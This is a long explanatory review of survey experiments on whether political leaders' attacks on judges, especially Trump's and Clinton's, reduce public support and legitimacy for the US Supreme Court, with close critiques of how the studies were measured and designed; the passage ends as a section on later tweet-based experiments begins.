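# How attacks by political leaders on judges erode public support for courts

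## Why courts need public support and how it is measured

Presidents, prime ministers and governing parties sometimes attack judges in public, most often after losing in court. Some call a ruling wrong, while others call the judge a fraud or press for the judge's removal. Political scientists have surveyed public attitudes to courts since the 1960s, and over the past decade they have run experiments to test whether such attacks change those attitudes. The question matters because judges cannot force a government to obey their orders.

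Alexander Hamilton wrote in *The Federalist 78*, a 1788 essay defending the proposed US Constitution, that the executive holds the sword and the legislature the purse, while the courts have "neither force nor will, but merely judgment" and need the executive's help even to enforce their judgments. Armaly argues in *Influence of Politicians on Public Support for the Judiciary* that an elected official is unlikely to enforce an unpopular court's rulings if doing so would lose votes. Officials in the American South refused to desegregate schools after the Supreme Court's 1954 ruling in *Brown v. Board of Education*, and their white voters largely agreed with them. When voters expect officials to obey a court, officials have an electoral reason to comply. The political scientist Jay Krehbiel points out in a podcast interview, *Can judicial review stop a lawless executive?* (Grossmann 2025), that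 opposition politicians also consider public opinion when deciding how to respond to a government that mishandles a ruling.

### Specific and diffuse support

Most of this research uses terms from the political scientist David Easton. Specific support is approval of what a court is currently doing, such as its recent rulings. Diffuse support is willingness to keep a court's powers and independence intact even when one dislikes its rulings. Easton called diffuse support "a reservoir of favorable attitudes or good will", and *Has Trump Trumped the Courts?* (Nelson and Gibson 2018) takes that phrase as its starting point.

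Researchers also call diffuse support "legitimacy", by which they mean how far people accept a court's authority, whether or not the court deserves it. James Gibson, whose survey questions much of the American research relies on, writes in *Performance Evaluations Are Not Legitimacy Judgments* (2017) that "legitimacy is for losers". It matters for the losing side because people who got the ruling they wanted need no further reason to accept it.

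### From answers to a score

Researchers measure specific support with one question, which asks whether people approve of the way the court is doing its job. Legitimacy is more abstract, so researchers ask how far people agree with several statements about curbing the court. Gibson used seven statements in 2016, Nelson and Gibson used three, and Davis and Hitt (2026) use six in *Supremely Polarizing*. Answers run from 1 (strongly agree) to 5 (strongly disagree). Every statement is hostile to the court, so a higher number means more support.

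Here are Nelson and Gibson's three statements, partly paraphrased, with an invented respondent's answers before and after she reads a politician's attack on the Supreme Court.

| Statement | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| If the Court kept handing down unpopular rulings, "it might be better to do away with the Court altogether" | 4 | 4 |
| The Court "ought to be made less independent" so that it listens more to the people | 4 | 3 |
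| The Court inevitably gets mixed up in politics, so "we ought to have stronger means of controlling the Court" | 3 | 2 |
| Average | 3.67 | 3.00 |

Her score has dropped by 0.67. She still opposes abolishing the Court, but she has moved from opposing a less independent Court to having no view, and she now wants more control over it.

Studies report such a change on different scales, which makes their numbers easy to misread. Davis and Hitt rescale the index to run from 0 to 1, so the same respondent goes from 0.67 to 0.50, a drop of 0.17. Armaly averages the seven statements, subtracts the earlier score from the later one and rescales the result to run from −1 to 1, which would also make her change −0.17. In 2016, Gibson sometimes counted how many of the seven statements a person answered in the Court's favour. He treated people who answered "don't know" as supporters when he reported what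 share of the public opposed the Court, but as unsupportive when he counted each person's favourable answers.

People answer the same question differently on different days, so a change in one person's answers is weak evidence that an attack had an effect. Armaly therefore had a control group answer the statements twice without reading any attack. If support had fallen by 0.05 in the control group and by 0.17 among those who read the attack, the attack would account for the difference of 0.12.

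### Approval, trust and legitimacy

Gibson's survey of May 2016 showed that the two kinds of support can differ widely. In it, 47 percent of respondents disapproved of the Supreme Court's job performance, but only 15 percent agreed that it might be better to do away with the Court if it kept making decisions most people disliked. Party loyalty affected approval of the Court's work but had little effect on its legitimacy. Among strong Republicans, 67 percent disapproved of the Court's work, compared with 34 percent of strong Democrats, yet strong Republicans took the Court's side on an average of 3.2 of the seven statements about legitimacy, close to the strong Democrats' 3.5. A quarter of the people who *strongly* disapproved of the Court's work still took its side on at least four.

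One of the seven statements, that the Court "gets too mixed up in politics", fits poorly with the others because a person can agree with it while wanting to leave all the Court's powers alone. In the same survey, 52 percent agreed with it. The indexes used by Armaly and by Davis and Hitt both include this statement, so some of the lost legitimacy they measure may be closer to a complaint about the Court's conduct.

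Approval and legitimacy seem to have become more closely linked since then. Gibson found a correlation of 0.39 between them in 2016, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect positive one. Davis and Hitt found 0.64 in September 2024. Part of the rise may come from the questions, though. Besides approval, Davis and Hitt ask whether the Court ignores what ordinary people think and whether it makes respondents "scared for the future of democracy". Someone with that fear has arguably begun to doubt the institution as well as its recent work. Davis and Hitt reply that a single approval question is too blunt to capture what Easton meant by specific support, and that none of their three questions mentions reforming the Court.

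Easton expected diffuse support to be independent of performance only for a while. Lasting discontent, he wrote in 1975, "may gradually erode even the strongest underlying bonds of attachment", and a sudden enough disappointment can do so quickly. In some places, though, diffuse support still holds steady when satisfaction with a court's performance changes. *Devolving Dobbs* (2025), a study of state supreme courts by Gibson and Michael Nelson, found that people's satisfaction with their state's high court shifted after the US Supreme Court returned the abortion question to the states, but their diffuse support for it did not.

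Polls in the news mostly measure approval, or else "trust" or "confidence", as the National Center for State Courts' *State of the State Courts* (2025) poll does. Approval is specific support, but researchers still disagree about how to classify trust.

Gibson, Caldeira and Spence, in *Measuring attitudes toward the United States Supreme Court* (2003), compared answers about confidence in the Court's leaders with several measures of legitimacy. Confidence reflected both long-term and short-term judgments, but it depended more on satisfaction with the Court's current performance. They therefore proposed new questions for measuring legitimacy. Rahul Hemrajani, in *Trust in the (Measures of Legitimacy of) Courts* (2026), concludes from older surveys and a new online one that trust is a valid indicator of legitimacy and that researchers were wrong to discard it. In an experiment on question wording,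 the most common ways of asking about trust also produced similar results, so researchers could use existing polls to compare courts across countries.

Both findings can be right, because an answer about trust can reflect both loyalty to the institution and a reaction to its latest rulings. That makes trust more useful for comparing courts across countries than for judging the effect of an attack. If trust falls after a president denounces a court, some of the people who lost trust may have come to dislike its recent decisions but would still object if the president ignored one. Outside the United States, though, trust is often the only question pollsters have asked consistently over many years, so evidence from those countries often has this limitation.

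### Kinds of attack

Attacks on courts vary in severity, and the mildest is criticism of a ruling. President Obama rebuked the Supreme Court in his 2010 State of the Union address for *Citizens United*, a decision on campaign spending, and Vice President Biden called the decision "dead wrong". Neither man disputed the Court's right to decide the case, although Senator John Cornyn complained that Obama was calling out the Court "for doing its job".

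An attack on a judge can be a personal insult or a challenge to the court's authority. Donald Trump called Gonzalo Curiel, a federal district judge, "a hater", which implies that Curiel could not rule fairly. Trump called another district judge, James Robart, a "so-called judge". This comes closer to denying a court's authority, because if Robart is not really a judge, nobody has to obey him. Nelson and Gibson quote the law professor Charles Geyh, who said that presidents have always disagreed with rulings, but that Trump was challenging the legitimacy of the court's role without reference to any law.

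In another type of attack, a politician calls for a judge or court to be punished or removed, for example by impeaching the judge or taking jurisdiction away from the court. Trump's suggestion that Congress break up the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals, which had ruled against him, is one example.

Politicians' statements often mix these kinds of attack, but the distinction matters because each kind relates differently to the survey questions. One standard survey item says that justices who consistently defy the majority should lose their posts. Anyone whom a politician persuades of that will, by definition, score lower on diffuse support. A person who comes to think that one ruling was a mistake may not score lower.

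### Source cues and net effects

Who makes the attack also matters. A source cue is the information conveyed by a speaker's identity rather than by the statement itself. Armaly cites earlier research in which Democrats liked a Supreme Court decision better when they believed that a "Democratic majority" had reached it. When a politician attacks a court, people who like him may think less of the court, while those who loathe him may conclude from his hostility that the court is worth defending, a reaction called a backlash.

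The net effect is the change in average support across the whole public, and it can mask large opposite shifts among different groups. Suppose 45 percent of voters like a president, 45 percent dislike him and the rest are indifferent. His attack lowers diffuse support by 0.10 among his admirers, on the 0-to-1 scale, and raises it by 0.08 among his opponents. The national average falls by only 0.009, too little for an ordinary poll to detect. Yet the two groups have moved 0.18 apart, and the president's admirers, whose votes he needs, are now more willing to see the court curbed.

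### What experiments and polls can show

In a survey experiment, researchers randomly assign some people to read an attack and others to read a different text or none. Because the groups otherwise differ only by chance, a difference in their average answers that is too large to be luck comes from the text. Survey experiments therefore show cause and effect more clearly than other methods.

The situation in an experiment is artificial. Writing in the American Political Science Association's *Law & Courts Newsletter* (2026), Gibson objects that many research designs create "100% awareness" of events that much of the public never hears about. An experiment can therefore overstate an attack's effect on a country. It can also understate the effect, because respondents typically read one short passage, once, while a real campaign against judges can last for years. Davis and Hitt make this point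 about unwelcome rulings. They write that it "strains credulity" to think a single exposure in a survey would shake diffuse support, so a finding of no effect is weak evidence about the effect of repeated exposure. The same caution applies to attacks. Researchers also cannot learn how long an effect lasts unless they survey the same respondents again later.

Polls repeated over time, by contrast, capture the effect of what people actually heard, in the amounts they heard it, but they seldom show which event caused a change. The best-known example is the Supreme Court's *Dobbs* ruling of June 2022, which ended the nationwide right to abortion. In Davis and Hitt's repeated interviews with the same panel of Americans, diffuse support among Democrats fell by 0.07 on the 0-to-1 scale between May and June of that year, a drop of almost 15 percent. Gibson calls the change after *Dobbs* the largest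 in support for an institution that social scientists have ever documented, and he attributes it to the ruling, which came just after the Court had moved sharply to the right. Davis and Hitt think *Dobbs* was only part of the cause. They also point to bitterly contested appointments, a run of big cases that Democrats lost, and the way politicians and the media talked about the Court.

Polls alone cannot settle that argument because events, in Gibson's phrase, "occur in bundles". In the summer of 2022, for example, a researcher could have blamed political attacks for a fall in support that the ruling caused. Gibson also notes that many people hear about courts through churches and other intermediaries, and that the news can take a while to reach them. A poll in the week after an attack may therefore miss its effect, and by the next poll something else has usually happened that could also have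 changed support.

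## The 2016 experiments with criticism attributed to Clinton and Trump

In *Source Cues and Public Support for the Supreme Court*, an early test of source cues, Clark and Kastellec (2015) examined whether support for the Court's independence depends on who proposes to limit it. They ran three online surveys between February and May 2012, with 494, 1,311 and 552 responses. The respondents came from Mechanical Turk, an Amazon service that pays people to do small tasks. They were younger, better educated and more Democratic than the US population, and only 15 percent were Republicans.

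All three surveys included a question about replacing life tenure for federal judges with 18-year terms. Two also included a question about letting the president and Congress reverse Supreme Court decisions they disagreed with. Political scientists call such measures court-curbing. Respondents were randomly assigned to read that "some people", "some Democrats" or "some Republicans" had proposed the change. The table shows estimated approval of each proposal, adjusted for age, education, sex and race.

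| Proposal | Respondents | Proposed by "some Democrats" | Proposed by "some Republicans" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18-year terms | Democrats | 78% | 59% |
| | Independents | 75% | 73% |
| | Republicans | 56% | 74% |
| Reversing decisions | Democrats | 38% | 25% |
| | Independents | 20% | 24% |
| | Republicans | 23% | 33% |

Who proposed ending life tenure made little difference to independents but clearly mattered to partisans. Democrats who read that fellow Democrats wanted the change were no more supportive than those who read that "some people" did, but Democrats disliked the proposal when it came from Republicans. Clark and Kastellec drew a fairly reassuring conclusion from this pattern. They argued that a Republican attack on the Court would leave Republicans' views unchanged and increase Democrats' support for the Court, making a majority for curbing it less likely.

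Republicans were somewhat more willing to let politicians reverse decisions when their own party proposed it than when "some people" did, which fits that conclusion badly. However, only 217 Republicans answered, and the difference was not statistically significant by the usual standard. Clark and Kastellec also concede that any party label might make people less receptive to a proposal, which would hide a real influence from their own party. Attributing a proposal to "some Democrats" is also a weak substitute for attributing it to a leader whom people admire.

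### The same seven statements, asked twice

In his doctoral dissertation, *Supreme Court Legitimacy in the Contemporary Era*, Armaly (2017) attributed the criticism to Hillary Clinton and Donald Trump instead of anonymous partisans. He also measured diffuse support with the seven standard statements, whereas Clark and Kastellec's questions mixed diffuse and specific support. His later account of the study in a textbook chapter differs from the dissertation in important ways.

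The Clinton experiment had 708 respondents and took place in October 2016, while she was running for president. The Trump experiment had 503 respondents and took place after the election, when he was president-elect. (The dissertation dates it to December, but the chapter dates it to November.) Both samples came from Mechanical Turk.

Everyone first responded to the seven statements and rated their feelings toward the politician from 0 (very cold) to 100 (very warm). Armaly collected the ratings before he divided people into groups, so the attack could not influence the ratings. He used ratings instead of party membership because many Democrats disliked Clinton that year and many Republicans disliked Trump.

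Questions about age, income and education followed, meant to make people forget their first answers. The control group then answered the seven statements again. The other group read that the politician had made "some controversial remarks" about the Supreme Court in a speech to supporters, and then saw the seven statements again, this time attributed to the politician. For example, after first being asked whether the Court ought to be made less independent, they were now told that Clinton (or Trump) had said so and asked whether they agreed. The statements were general complaints about the Court and mentioned no particular ruling.

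### How supporters and opponents reacted

In the control group, feelings about the politician made no difference to how people's support for the Court changed between rounds. After reading the attack attributed to Clinton, people who disliked her supported the Court more, people who liked her supported it less, and those in between showed no clear change. Armaly's accounts differ on the result for Trump.

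| | Dissertation | Textbook chapter |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinton:** support for the Court rose | ratings 0–30 | ratings 0–30 |
| no clear change | 30–55 | 30–55 |
| support fell | 55–100 | 55–100 |
| gap between coldest and warmest raters | 15% | 0.93 units (46% of the scale) |
| **Trump:** support for the Court rose | ratings 0–56 | ratings 0–20 |
| no clear change | 57–100 | 20–50 |
| support fell | no clear fall | 50–100 |
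| gap between coldest and warmest raters | 13% | 0.64 units (32% of the scale) |

The chapter's gaps are so large that they are hard to believe. They are on a scale from −1 to 1, where one unit equals four points on the five-point answer scale, so a gap of 0.93 is 3.7 points. If both sides moved equally, Clinton's warmest admirers would have dropped almost two points on the average statement and her coldest critics would have risen almost two. A critic who started at 4 out of 5 could rise only one point.

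The dissertation offers a way to check. Armaly estimated there that Clinton's attack raised support by 0.10 among people who rated her at 0, and he let the effect change along a straight line as the rating rose:

effect of the attack = 0.10 − (*b* × rating)

He reports *b* as 0.00, rounded to two decimal places. The line must cross zero between ratings of 30 and 55, where he found no clear effect, so *b* must lie between roughly 0.0018 and 0.0033. That puts the effect at a rating of 100 between −0.08 and −0.23, and the whole gap between 0.18 and 0.33. The dissertation's 15 percent would be 0.30 if it refers to the full range from −1 to 1. The smaller figures are therefore probably closer to the truth, but they still describe a large effect, since 0.25 on this scale is a full point on the five-point answers.

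The straight line also makes the finding about the middle less informative. A line that starts above zero and ends below it must cross zero, so the model would show an unmoved group in the middle even if lukewarm respondents had reacted quite differently.

The more important disagreement is over whether Trump's supporters turned against the Court. In the dissertation, Armaly found no measurable turn against it and guessed that people are warier of endorsing such criticism when the critic is about to take office. *Why an attack on the Supreme Court by Donald Trump could hurt* (Armaly 2018) and the chapter both report that his supporters did turn against it. In all the versions, each politician's opponents became more supportive of the Court. These experiments therefore provide stronger evidence of backlash among opponents than of lost support among Trump's followers.

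Each politician's average rating gives a rough estimate of the attack's net effect, because when an effect changes linearly with the rating, its average over a sample equals its value at the average rating. Clinton's average was about 44, a rating at which support did not clearly change, so her attack did the Court little or no net harm in this sample. Trump's average was between 45 and 48. According to the chapter, support did not clearly change at those ratings either, but according to the dissertation, his attack slightly raised average support for the Court. The results would be worse for the Court in a country with a larger share of people who admire either politician than these samples had.

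In 2016, strong Democrats and strong Republicans gave the Court similar diffuse support, but Davis and Hitt now find Republicans consistently more supportive than Democrats. If people still reacted as they did in 2016, a Republican president's attack would reduce support for the Court among Republicans, who now support it most, and the backlash would come from Democrats, who start from a lower level of support.

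### Following a leader or learning about the Court

An admirer of Clinton who turns against the Court may simply be following Clinton, or she may have taken the attack as a clue to the Court's ideology, which Americans find much harder to identify than that of a president or Congress. Someone who knows that Clinton is liberal and hears her attack the Court could reasonably infer that it is conservative, and a liberal would then have her own reason to support it less. Armaly considers this second possibility far less worrying, because people would be reacting to an institution they disagree with and not just to a politician's wishes.

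To test this, he asked people to place themselves and the Court on a five-point ideological scale before and after the attack. If learning explains the results, support should rise among people who come to see the Court as closer to them and fall among people who come to see it as further away. For example, a moderate liberal at 2 might first put the Court at 5, the conservative end, and afterwards at 3. Her distance from the Court would shrink from 3 points to 1, so her support should rise.

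Feelings about the politician predicted changes in support much better than changes in distance did. In the dissertation, rating Clinton one standard deviation more warmly predicted an additional shift against the Court of 0.46 standard deviations. The figure for Trump was 0.34. In the Clinton experiment, the figure for distance was 0.07, which Armaly could not distinguish from zero. He concludes that people respond "based exclusively on whether they like the politician".

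"Exclusively" is too strong, and his own earlier accounts are more cautious. According to the dissertation, people in both experiments who came to see the Court as closer raised their support a little. According to Armaly's 2018 article, they did not, but people in the Trump experiment who came to see the Court as further away lowered theirs. These two accounts of the same data seem incompatible.

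The test also tends to understate the effect of learning, because subtracting one rough five-point distance from another gives a noisy measure, and noise makes a real effect look smaller. It also covers only learning about where the Court stands between left and right. A Trump voter who trusts his judgment might conclude from his attack that the justices are dishonest, which would reduce her support without changing where she places the Court. Liking a speaker is also not quite the same as believing him. In *How does hyperpoliticized rhetoric affect the US Supreme court's legitimacy?*, Nelson and Gibson found that criticism harmed the Court's legitimacy only among people who thought its source credible. Armaly's test still shows that left-right learning cannot account for most of the change he measured.

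### Agreement with the politician

The wording of the second round raises a more basic doubt. Its instructions asked people for their "level of agreement with Hillary Clinton's statements", or Trump's, and each statement carried the politician's name. All seven statements are hostile to the Court, so disagreeing with the politician always counts as supporting the Court. A woman who loathes Trump might have "somewhat disagreed" in the first round that the Court should be less independent, then "strongly" disagreed when told that Trump wants this. Her score for diffuse support would go up, though she may only want to reject Trump more firmly. An admirer who agreed out of loyalty would lose points in the same way. Such responses could produce the whole pattern Armaly found, including the backlash, without anyone changing their view of the Court.

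Clark and Kastellec's questions have a milder version of the same problem. A Democrat who likes 18-year terms might still distrust a Republican plan for them because she expects Republicans to write the details in their own favor. Her answer would then measure her trust in Republicans.

Researchers can avoid this problem by naming the politician in the attack but not in the questions that follow. If people's answers still shift, the shift reflects their views of the Court. A better design could ask the same people questions with and without the politician's name and measure how much smaller the effect is without it.

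Morgan, in *Experimentally Measuring Responsiveness to Criticisms of the U.S. Supreme Court as Antidemocractic*, ran a very similar experiment with 1,004 people in May and June 2019. They read a passage criticising the Court, which Morgan attributed at random to Democratic members of Congress, Republican members or a group from both parties. One version accused the justices of putting their own politics before the law, another of overriding the will of voters, and a third of weakening voters' say in government. Respondents then said how far they agreed with the passage, how credible the speakers were and whether they would donate to a candidate or group advocating the same thing. They also responded to six of the usual statements about the Court, with no politician's name attached, at the start of the survey and again after the passage.

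Party strongly affected whether people agreed with the criticism. Republicans rated a passage from Democrats about a third of the scale lower than one from Republicans, and people in both parties were more willing to donate when the criticism came from their own side. But criticism from their own party did not significantly change either Democrats' or Republicans' support for the Court. Morgan had also expected a backlash against criticism from the other party, which he called "roughing the ref", but found very little. Republicans supported the Court more after Democrats accused it of overriding voters than after Democrats accused it of weakening voters' say, but neither group's support had changed significantly from its earlier level.

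That result is to be expected if much of Armaly's effect was agreement with the speaker, but it doesn't prove that all of it was. Unnamed members of Congress arouse weaker feelings than Clinton or Trump. Morgan also used nine versions of the passage, each read by only about 50 Democrats and 40 Republicans, so he could easily have missed a modest change. People who see the same questions twice in one sitting may also repeat their answers to be consistent. Armaly's rewording made that less likely but introduced the ambiguity. Another survey some weeks later would help with both problems, though it might find a smaller effect, since Armaly acknowledges that support may "bounce back" if nobody repeats the criticism.

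Even so, agreement alone may be enough for a politician who wants to defy a court. In an experiment in *Executives Strike Back* (Montgomery, Rogol and Fleming 2024), some respondents read that an executive from their own party took offence at recent Supreme Court decisions and was threatening to ignore future ones. These respondents became more supportive of executives who refuse to comply. Partisans were also more likely to vote for a candidate who ignored a decision that had harmed their party.

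## The 2017 experiment comparing Trump with law professors

In August 2017, Nelson and Gibson ran an experiment that avoided the main problem with Armaly's questions. Trump's name appeared in the criticism that people read, but not in the statements they responded to afterwards. The sample was also better than Armaly's, which came from Mechanical Turk. The 2,111 respondents belonged to The American Panel Survey, a random sample of Americans whom Washington University in St. Louis surveys repeatedly.

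Half of the respondents read about criticism of the Supreme Court by Trump, and the other half about criticism by "a bipartisan group of distinguished law professors", whom the researchers included as a baseline for judging Trump's influence. The charge also varied. Some people read that the justices "too often do not follow what the Constitution says", and others that they are "really nothing more than politicians in robes". Each passage was two sentences long and mentioned no particular ruling.

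Everyone then responded to the three statements about abolishing the Court, making it less independent and controlling it more. They had also done so in June, so the researchers could subtract each person's June score from the August one. Many respondents had no firm view in June or no longer had one by August. On the statement about stronger control, 37.5 percent sided with the Court, 28.2 percent sided against it and about a third did neither.

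Nelson and Gibson expected the "politicians in robes" charge to do the most damage when it came from Trump. Earlier research had suggested that Americans know justices have ideological views and do not hold this against them, provided the justices seem sincere. Support is much lower among people who think justices act strategically and in their own interest, like other politicians. The phrase was already familiar. Neil Gorsuch had raised and rejected it at his Supreme Court confirmation hearing that March.

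### The professors did more harm

The table shows the average change in support between June and August, on the scale from 1 to 5.

| Critic | "Politicians in robes" | Not following the Constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Law professors | −0.32 | −0.03 |
| Trump | −0.07 | −0.11 |

A change of −0.32 is about what would result if every respondent moved one step against the Court on one of the three statements. On the 0-to-1 scale, it is a drop of 0.08, slightly more than the fall Davis and Hitt recorded among Democrats around the *Dobbs* ruling. It is hard to believe that one sentence from unnamed professors did lasting damage of that size. Respondents answered soon after reading it, and the researchers reported no later measurement in their 2018 article.

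The researchers used one-tailed tests, which calculate the probability, called a p-value, that chance alone would produce a gap at least this large in one chosen direction. A two-tailed test counts gaps in either direction, which usually doubles the p-value. Researchers conventionally treat a p-value below 0.05 as statistically significant.

Averaged over both critics, support fell by 0.19 after the political charge and by 0.08 after the legal one. The one-tailed p-value for that difference was 0.04, so the two-tailed value would have been about 0.08, above the usual cutoff. The difference between the professors' two charges was much clearer (p<0.001) and would be significant on either test. The difference between Trump's two charges was not significant (p=0.31), and neither was the difference between Trump and the professors when both charges were combined (p just under 0.11).

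The most striking difference is between the change of −0.32 after the professors made the political charge and the change of −0.07 after Trump made the same charge. Nelson and Gibson do not report a test of this difference, but a rough calculation from their other figures shows that the gap of 0.25 is nearly three times its standard error, the typical size of a difference due to chance. Chance is therefore an unlikely explanation.

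They also write that their conclusions hold for Republicans and Democrats separately. That fits poorly with Armaly's finding that people's reactions depended on how they felt about the politician. If Trump's supporters had turned against the Court and his opponents had rallied to it, support for the Court should have fallen more among Republicans after reading Trump than after reading the professors, and less among Democrats. However, splitting the four groups by party leaves only a few hundred people in each subgroup, too few to rule out modest differences.

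### The missing control group

Every respondent read some criticism of the Court, so the experiment had no control group like Armaly's and cannot show how much any one criticism lowered support. Nelson and Gibson argued that trends affecting everyone equally were not a concern, because they had assigned the texts at random and were measuring change. This is right for comparisons between the groups, since the gaps would stay the same if the summer's news lowered everyone's support by the same amount.

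To show how much this matters, the next table gives the effect of each criticism under two invented assumptions about how support would have changed anyway between June and August.

| Criticism | Measured change | Effect if support would have fallen by 0.10 anyway | Effect if support would have risen by 0.10 anyway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Professors, political | −0.32 | −0.22 | −0.42 |
| Professors, legal | −0.03 | +0.07 | −0.13 |
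| Trump, political | −0.07 | +0.03 | −0.17 |
| Trump, legal | −0.11 | −0.01 | −0.21 |

Trump's criticism had almost no effect under the first assumption and lowered support for the Court by about 0.2 points under the second. The researchers' conclusion that his criticisms "are not associated with change in support for the Court" is therefore stronger than their data justify, especially since average support fell in both of his groups. They did show that his political charge hurt the Court less than the professors' did.

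A control group would have solved this problem, but it would not have shown the effect of Trump's earlier attacks. He had been attacking judges since the 2016 campaign, and people inclined to believe him may already have lowered their opinion of the Court by June. In that case, the experiment could measure only the effect of one more attack, which might be small even if the earlier ones had a large effect.

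### Why people believed one critic and not another

In 2018 the researchers guessed that Trump's complaints had become so common that Americans treated them as "cheap talk". People seldom hear from law professors and may give more weight to professionals judging their own field.

A year later, in a short article in the *Journal of Politics*, Nelson and Gibson examined whether respondents found the critic credible. They drew on framing theory, which concerns how the description of an issue affects what people consider when they judge it. Under this theory, a description changes opinions only if people find its source credible. Consistent with this, criticism from Trump or from the professors reduced the Court's legitimacy only among people who believed that critic was credible. Credibility also affected whether people agreed with the criticism. Williams and Christiani (2023), in *Are You Talking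 to Me?*, describe the harm as limited to people with high confidence in the critic, who may be a smaller group than those who find the critic credible.

This makes "cheap talk" a less convincing explanation. If repetition had made Trump's words ineffective, the people who trusted him should have ignored them too. Nelson and Gibson concluded that he posed only a limited threat to the Court because most Americans distrusted him, and warned that a more credible critic could do considerable damage with similar attacks. Their conclusion about Trump therefore would not apply to a country whose leader is widely trusted.

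Support fell by only 0.03 when law professors said that the justices often do not follow the Constitution. Credibility does not explain why the effect was so small, because law professors are especially qualified to judge that question. Perhaps the criticism sounded like an ordinary disagreement among lawyers. The content of the charge seems to matter as well as the speaker.

The wording of the questions may have contributed. One of the three statements begins by saying that the Court inevitably "gets mixed up in politics", which is close to calling the justices politicians in robes. Someone who had just accepted that charge from a law professor would find it easier to agree with the statement. The researchers reported only the combined score for the three statements, so we don't know how much the wording contributed.

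Unlike Trump, the professors were experts, came from both parties, and had not spent the year fighting the courts over their own policies. Any of these differences could have made them more persuasive.

### Credibility and liking

Armaly explained his results by how warmly people felt about the politician. For Trump, warmth and trust mostly predict the same thing, because people who like him tend to believe him. But few respondents can have had strong feelings about the unnamed law professors, so trust in their expertise explains the fall of 0.32 better than warmth does.

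The explanations also imply different reactions among a politician's opponents. Someone who does not find Trump credible has a reason to ignore his attack, but no obvious reason to think better of the Court. A backlash also requires active dislike, and it can change the attack's net effect. Suppose 40 percent of the public trust a president and his attack lowers their support by 0.10 on the 0-to-1 scale. If everyone else ignores him, average support falls by 0.04. If half the public dislike him and raise their support by 0.08, the average does not change.

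However, credibility depends partly on party. In Morgan's 2019 experiment, Democrats rated Republican lawmakers 0.11 less credible than Democratic lawmakers who made the same criticisms, apparently on a scale from 0 to 1. Republicans rated Democratic lawmakers 0.19 less credible than their own. Both groups found a bipartisan group of lawmakers about as credible as their own party, which suggests the word "bipartisan" helped the law professors.

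Credibility may be necessary for an attack to do harm, but it is not always enough. Morgan found no significant fall in support even after criticism from people's own party.

Researchers can randomly assign which critic a person reads, but not whether that person trusts Trump. People who trusted Trump in 2017 differed from those who did not in their party, news sources and probably readiness to suspect judges. Some of those differences could explain why people who trusted him reacted more strongly. The 2019 result is therefore weaker evidence about cause and effect than the comparison between the four texts.

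Researchers can vary a source's credibility directly. *The persuasive effects of social cues and source effects on misinformation susceptibility* reports an experiment in which 790 liberals and conservatives judged news headlines. The researchers described the source as leaning left or right and, separately, as high or low in credibility, so they could distinguish trust in a source from political agreement with it. In *Is it the Message or the Messenger?*, Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst (2023) separated the effect of the speaker from that of the words. They played people speeches on immigration by Obama and Trump and compared the effects with those of identical speeches read by an actor. They found that the presidents could influence beliefs beyond the content of what they said. Either method would work for studying attacks on courts.

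Shared politics also matters when someone defends a court. Williams and Christiani had people read reassurances from Supreme Court justices that the Court is not political, and varied which justice gave them. The reassurances generally worked better on people who shared the justice's ideology. Courts may therefore struggle to reassure the people most inclined to believe their critics.

### Fontana's objection

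The law professor Fontana (2018), in *How Do People Think About the Supreme Court When They Care?*, accepted that the experiment was sound on its own terms. But he objected that it measured opinions when little was at stake, and so had helped create "a false sense of security" about public support for the Court. People can easily say they respect a court when they are not thinking about anything it has done to them, but the danger to that support comes when they are angry or frightened.

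Fontana thought the texts were too mild to test the effect of Trump's attacks on judges. A "recent speech" about "the role of the U.S. Supreme Court" sounds remote and academic, and a remark about judges' robes is unlikely to upset anyone. He would have used Trump's own words. After Judge Robart blocked the travel ban in February 2017, Trump tweeted that the judge had "put our country in such peril" and that people should blame him and the court system "if something happens". That tweet linked a judge to a possible terrorist attack. It also reached people during the dispute, whereas survey respondents usually hear about events after feelings have cooled.

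Mild wording cannot by itself explain why Trump's version had less effect, because support fell by 0.32 when the law professors made the same charge about politicians in robes in the same flat language. The mild wording could still have weakened both versions, and Trump's followers may respond differently to his usual language than to a paraphrase.

Morgan's passages were longer and harsher. In one, the speaker accused the Court of "undermining our democratic form of government", and in another, the speaker expressed deep concern about the country's future. These passages also did not significantly reduce support, so stronger language is not enough to produce a large effect. But they named no ruling or policy, because the same words had to be believable from either party. The results therefore address the objection about tone better than the one about stakes. Even with these passages, 21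 percent of respondents wrongly answered at least one of two simple questions about who was speaking and whether the passage praised the Court.

Some later researchers used Trump's actual tweets about judges, and others have used video. PsyPost's *Elite rhetoric about Trump's prosecution had limited impact* describes an experiment from late 2023 with nearly 3,000 Republicans and independents. Some watched a recording of Trump denouncing the criminal charges against him as "election interference", others watched the special counsel, Jack Smith, defend the prosecution, and a control group watched an unrelated video. The effects were limited, even though the prosecution was real and Trump spoke for himself. But Trump was attacking a prosecution, and people may have firmer opinions about whether he should stand trial than about how much power a court should have.

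Timing is harder to reproduce. Fontana borrowed the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's distinction between fast, emotional thinking and slow, deliberate thinking, and argued that surveys mostly capture the slow kind. A president can decide to defy a court order within hours. If a bomb had just gone off in the New York subway, people might care more about whether the Court was keeping them safe than about whether it was legitimate. Fontana's earlier experiments with Donald Braman had found that attitudes such as legitimacy matter less when a ruling's practical consequences are more prominent. Frost's July 2018 summary for the legal website SCOTUSblog, *Nelson, Gibson and Fontana on the public's support for the Supreme Court*, went further than Fontana did, saying this research showed that support "would dissolve" when the stakes are high.

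Attacks outside an experiment can have the qualities that Fontana found missing. In *Trump's attacks fuel Supreme Court's sinking public approval* (2026), Stohr reported that Trump's tirades after losing cases had contributed to a decline in the Court's approval among Republicans. This fits the objection, but approval measures specific support, and the rulings that provoked the tirades may also have contributed to the decline.

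Fontana also doubted that the survey statements predict what people do. Respondents may endorse judicial independence because they know they are supposed to, and then vote for a presidential candidate who threatens it. He and Braman had tried to avoid this problem by asking a more practical question, such as whether Congress or the Court should decide a case about gay marriage or gun rights. The experiment by Montgomery and colleagues partly supports his doubt, because partisans were more willing to vote for a candidate who ignored a ruling that had harmed their party. Stable answers to the three statements would not help a court much if its supporters voted that way.

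## Later experiments with Trump's tweets and the 2020 election

Fontana had wanted researchers to use Trump's own words, and two later teams did. Kromphardt and Salamone (2021), in *Unpresidented!*, showed people Trump's tweets about federal judges, then measured their specific and diffuse support for the Supreme Court. The attacks changed only specific support, and the change depended on how committed people already were to democratic values such as tolerance, individual liberty and the rule of law.

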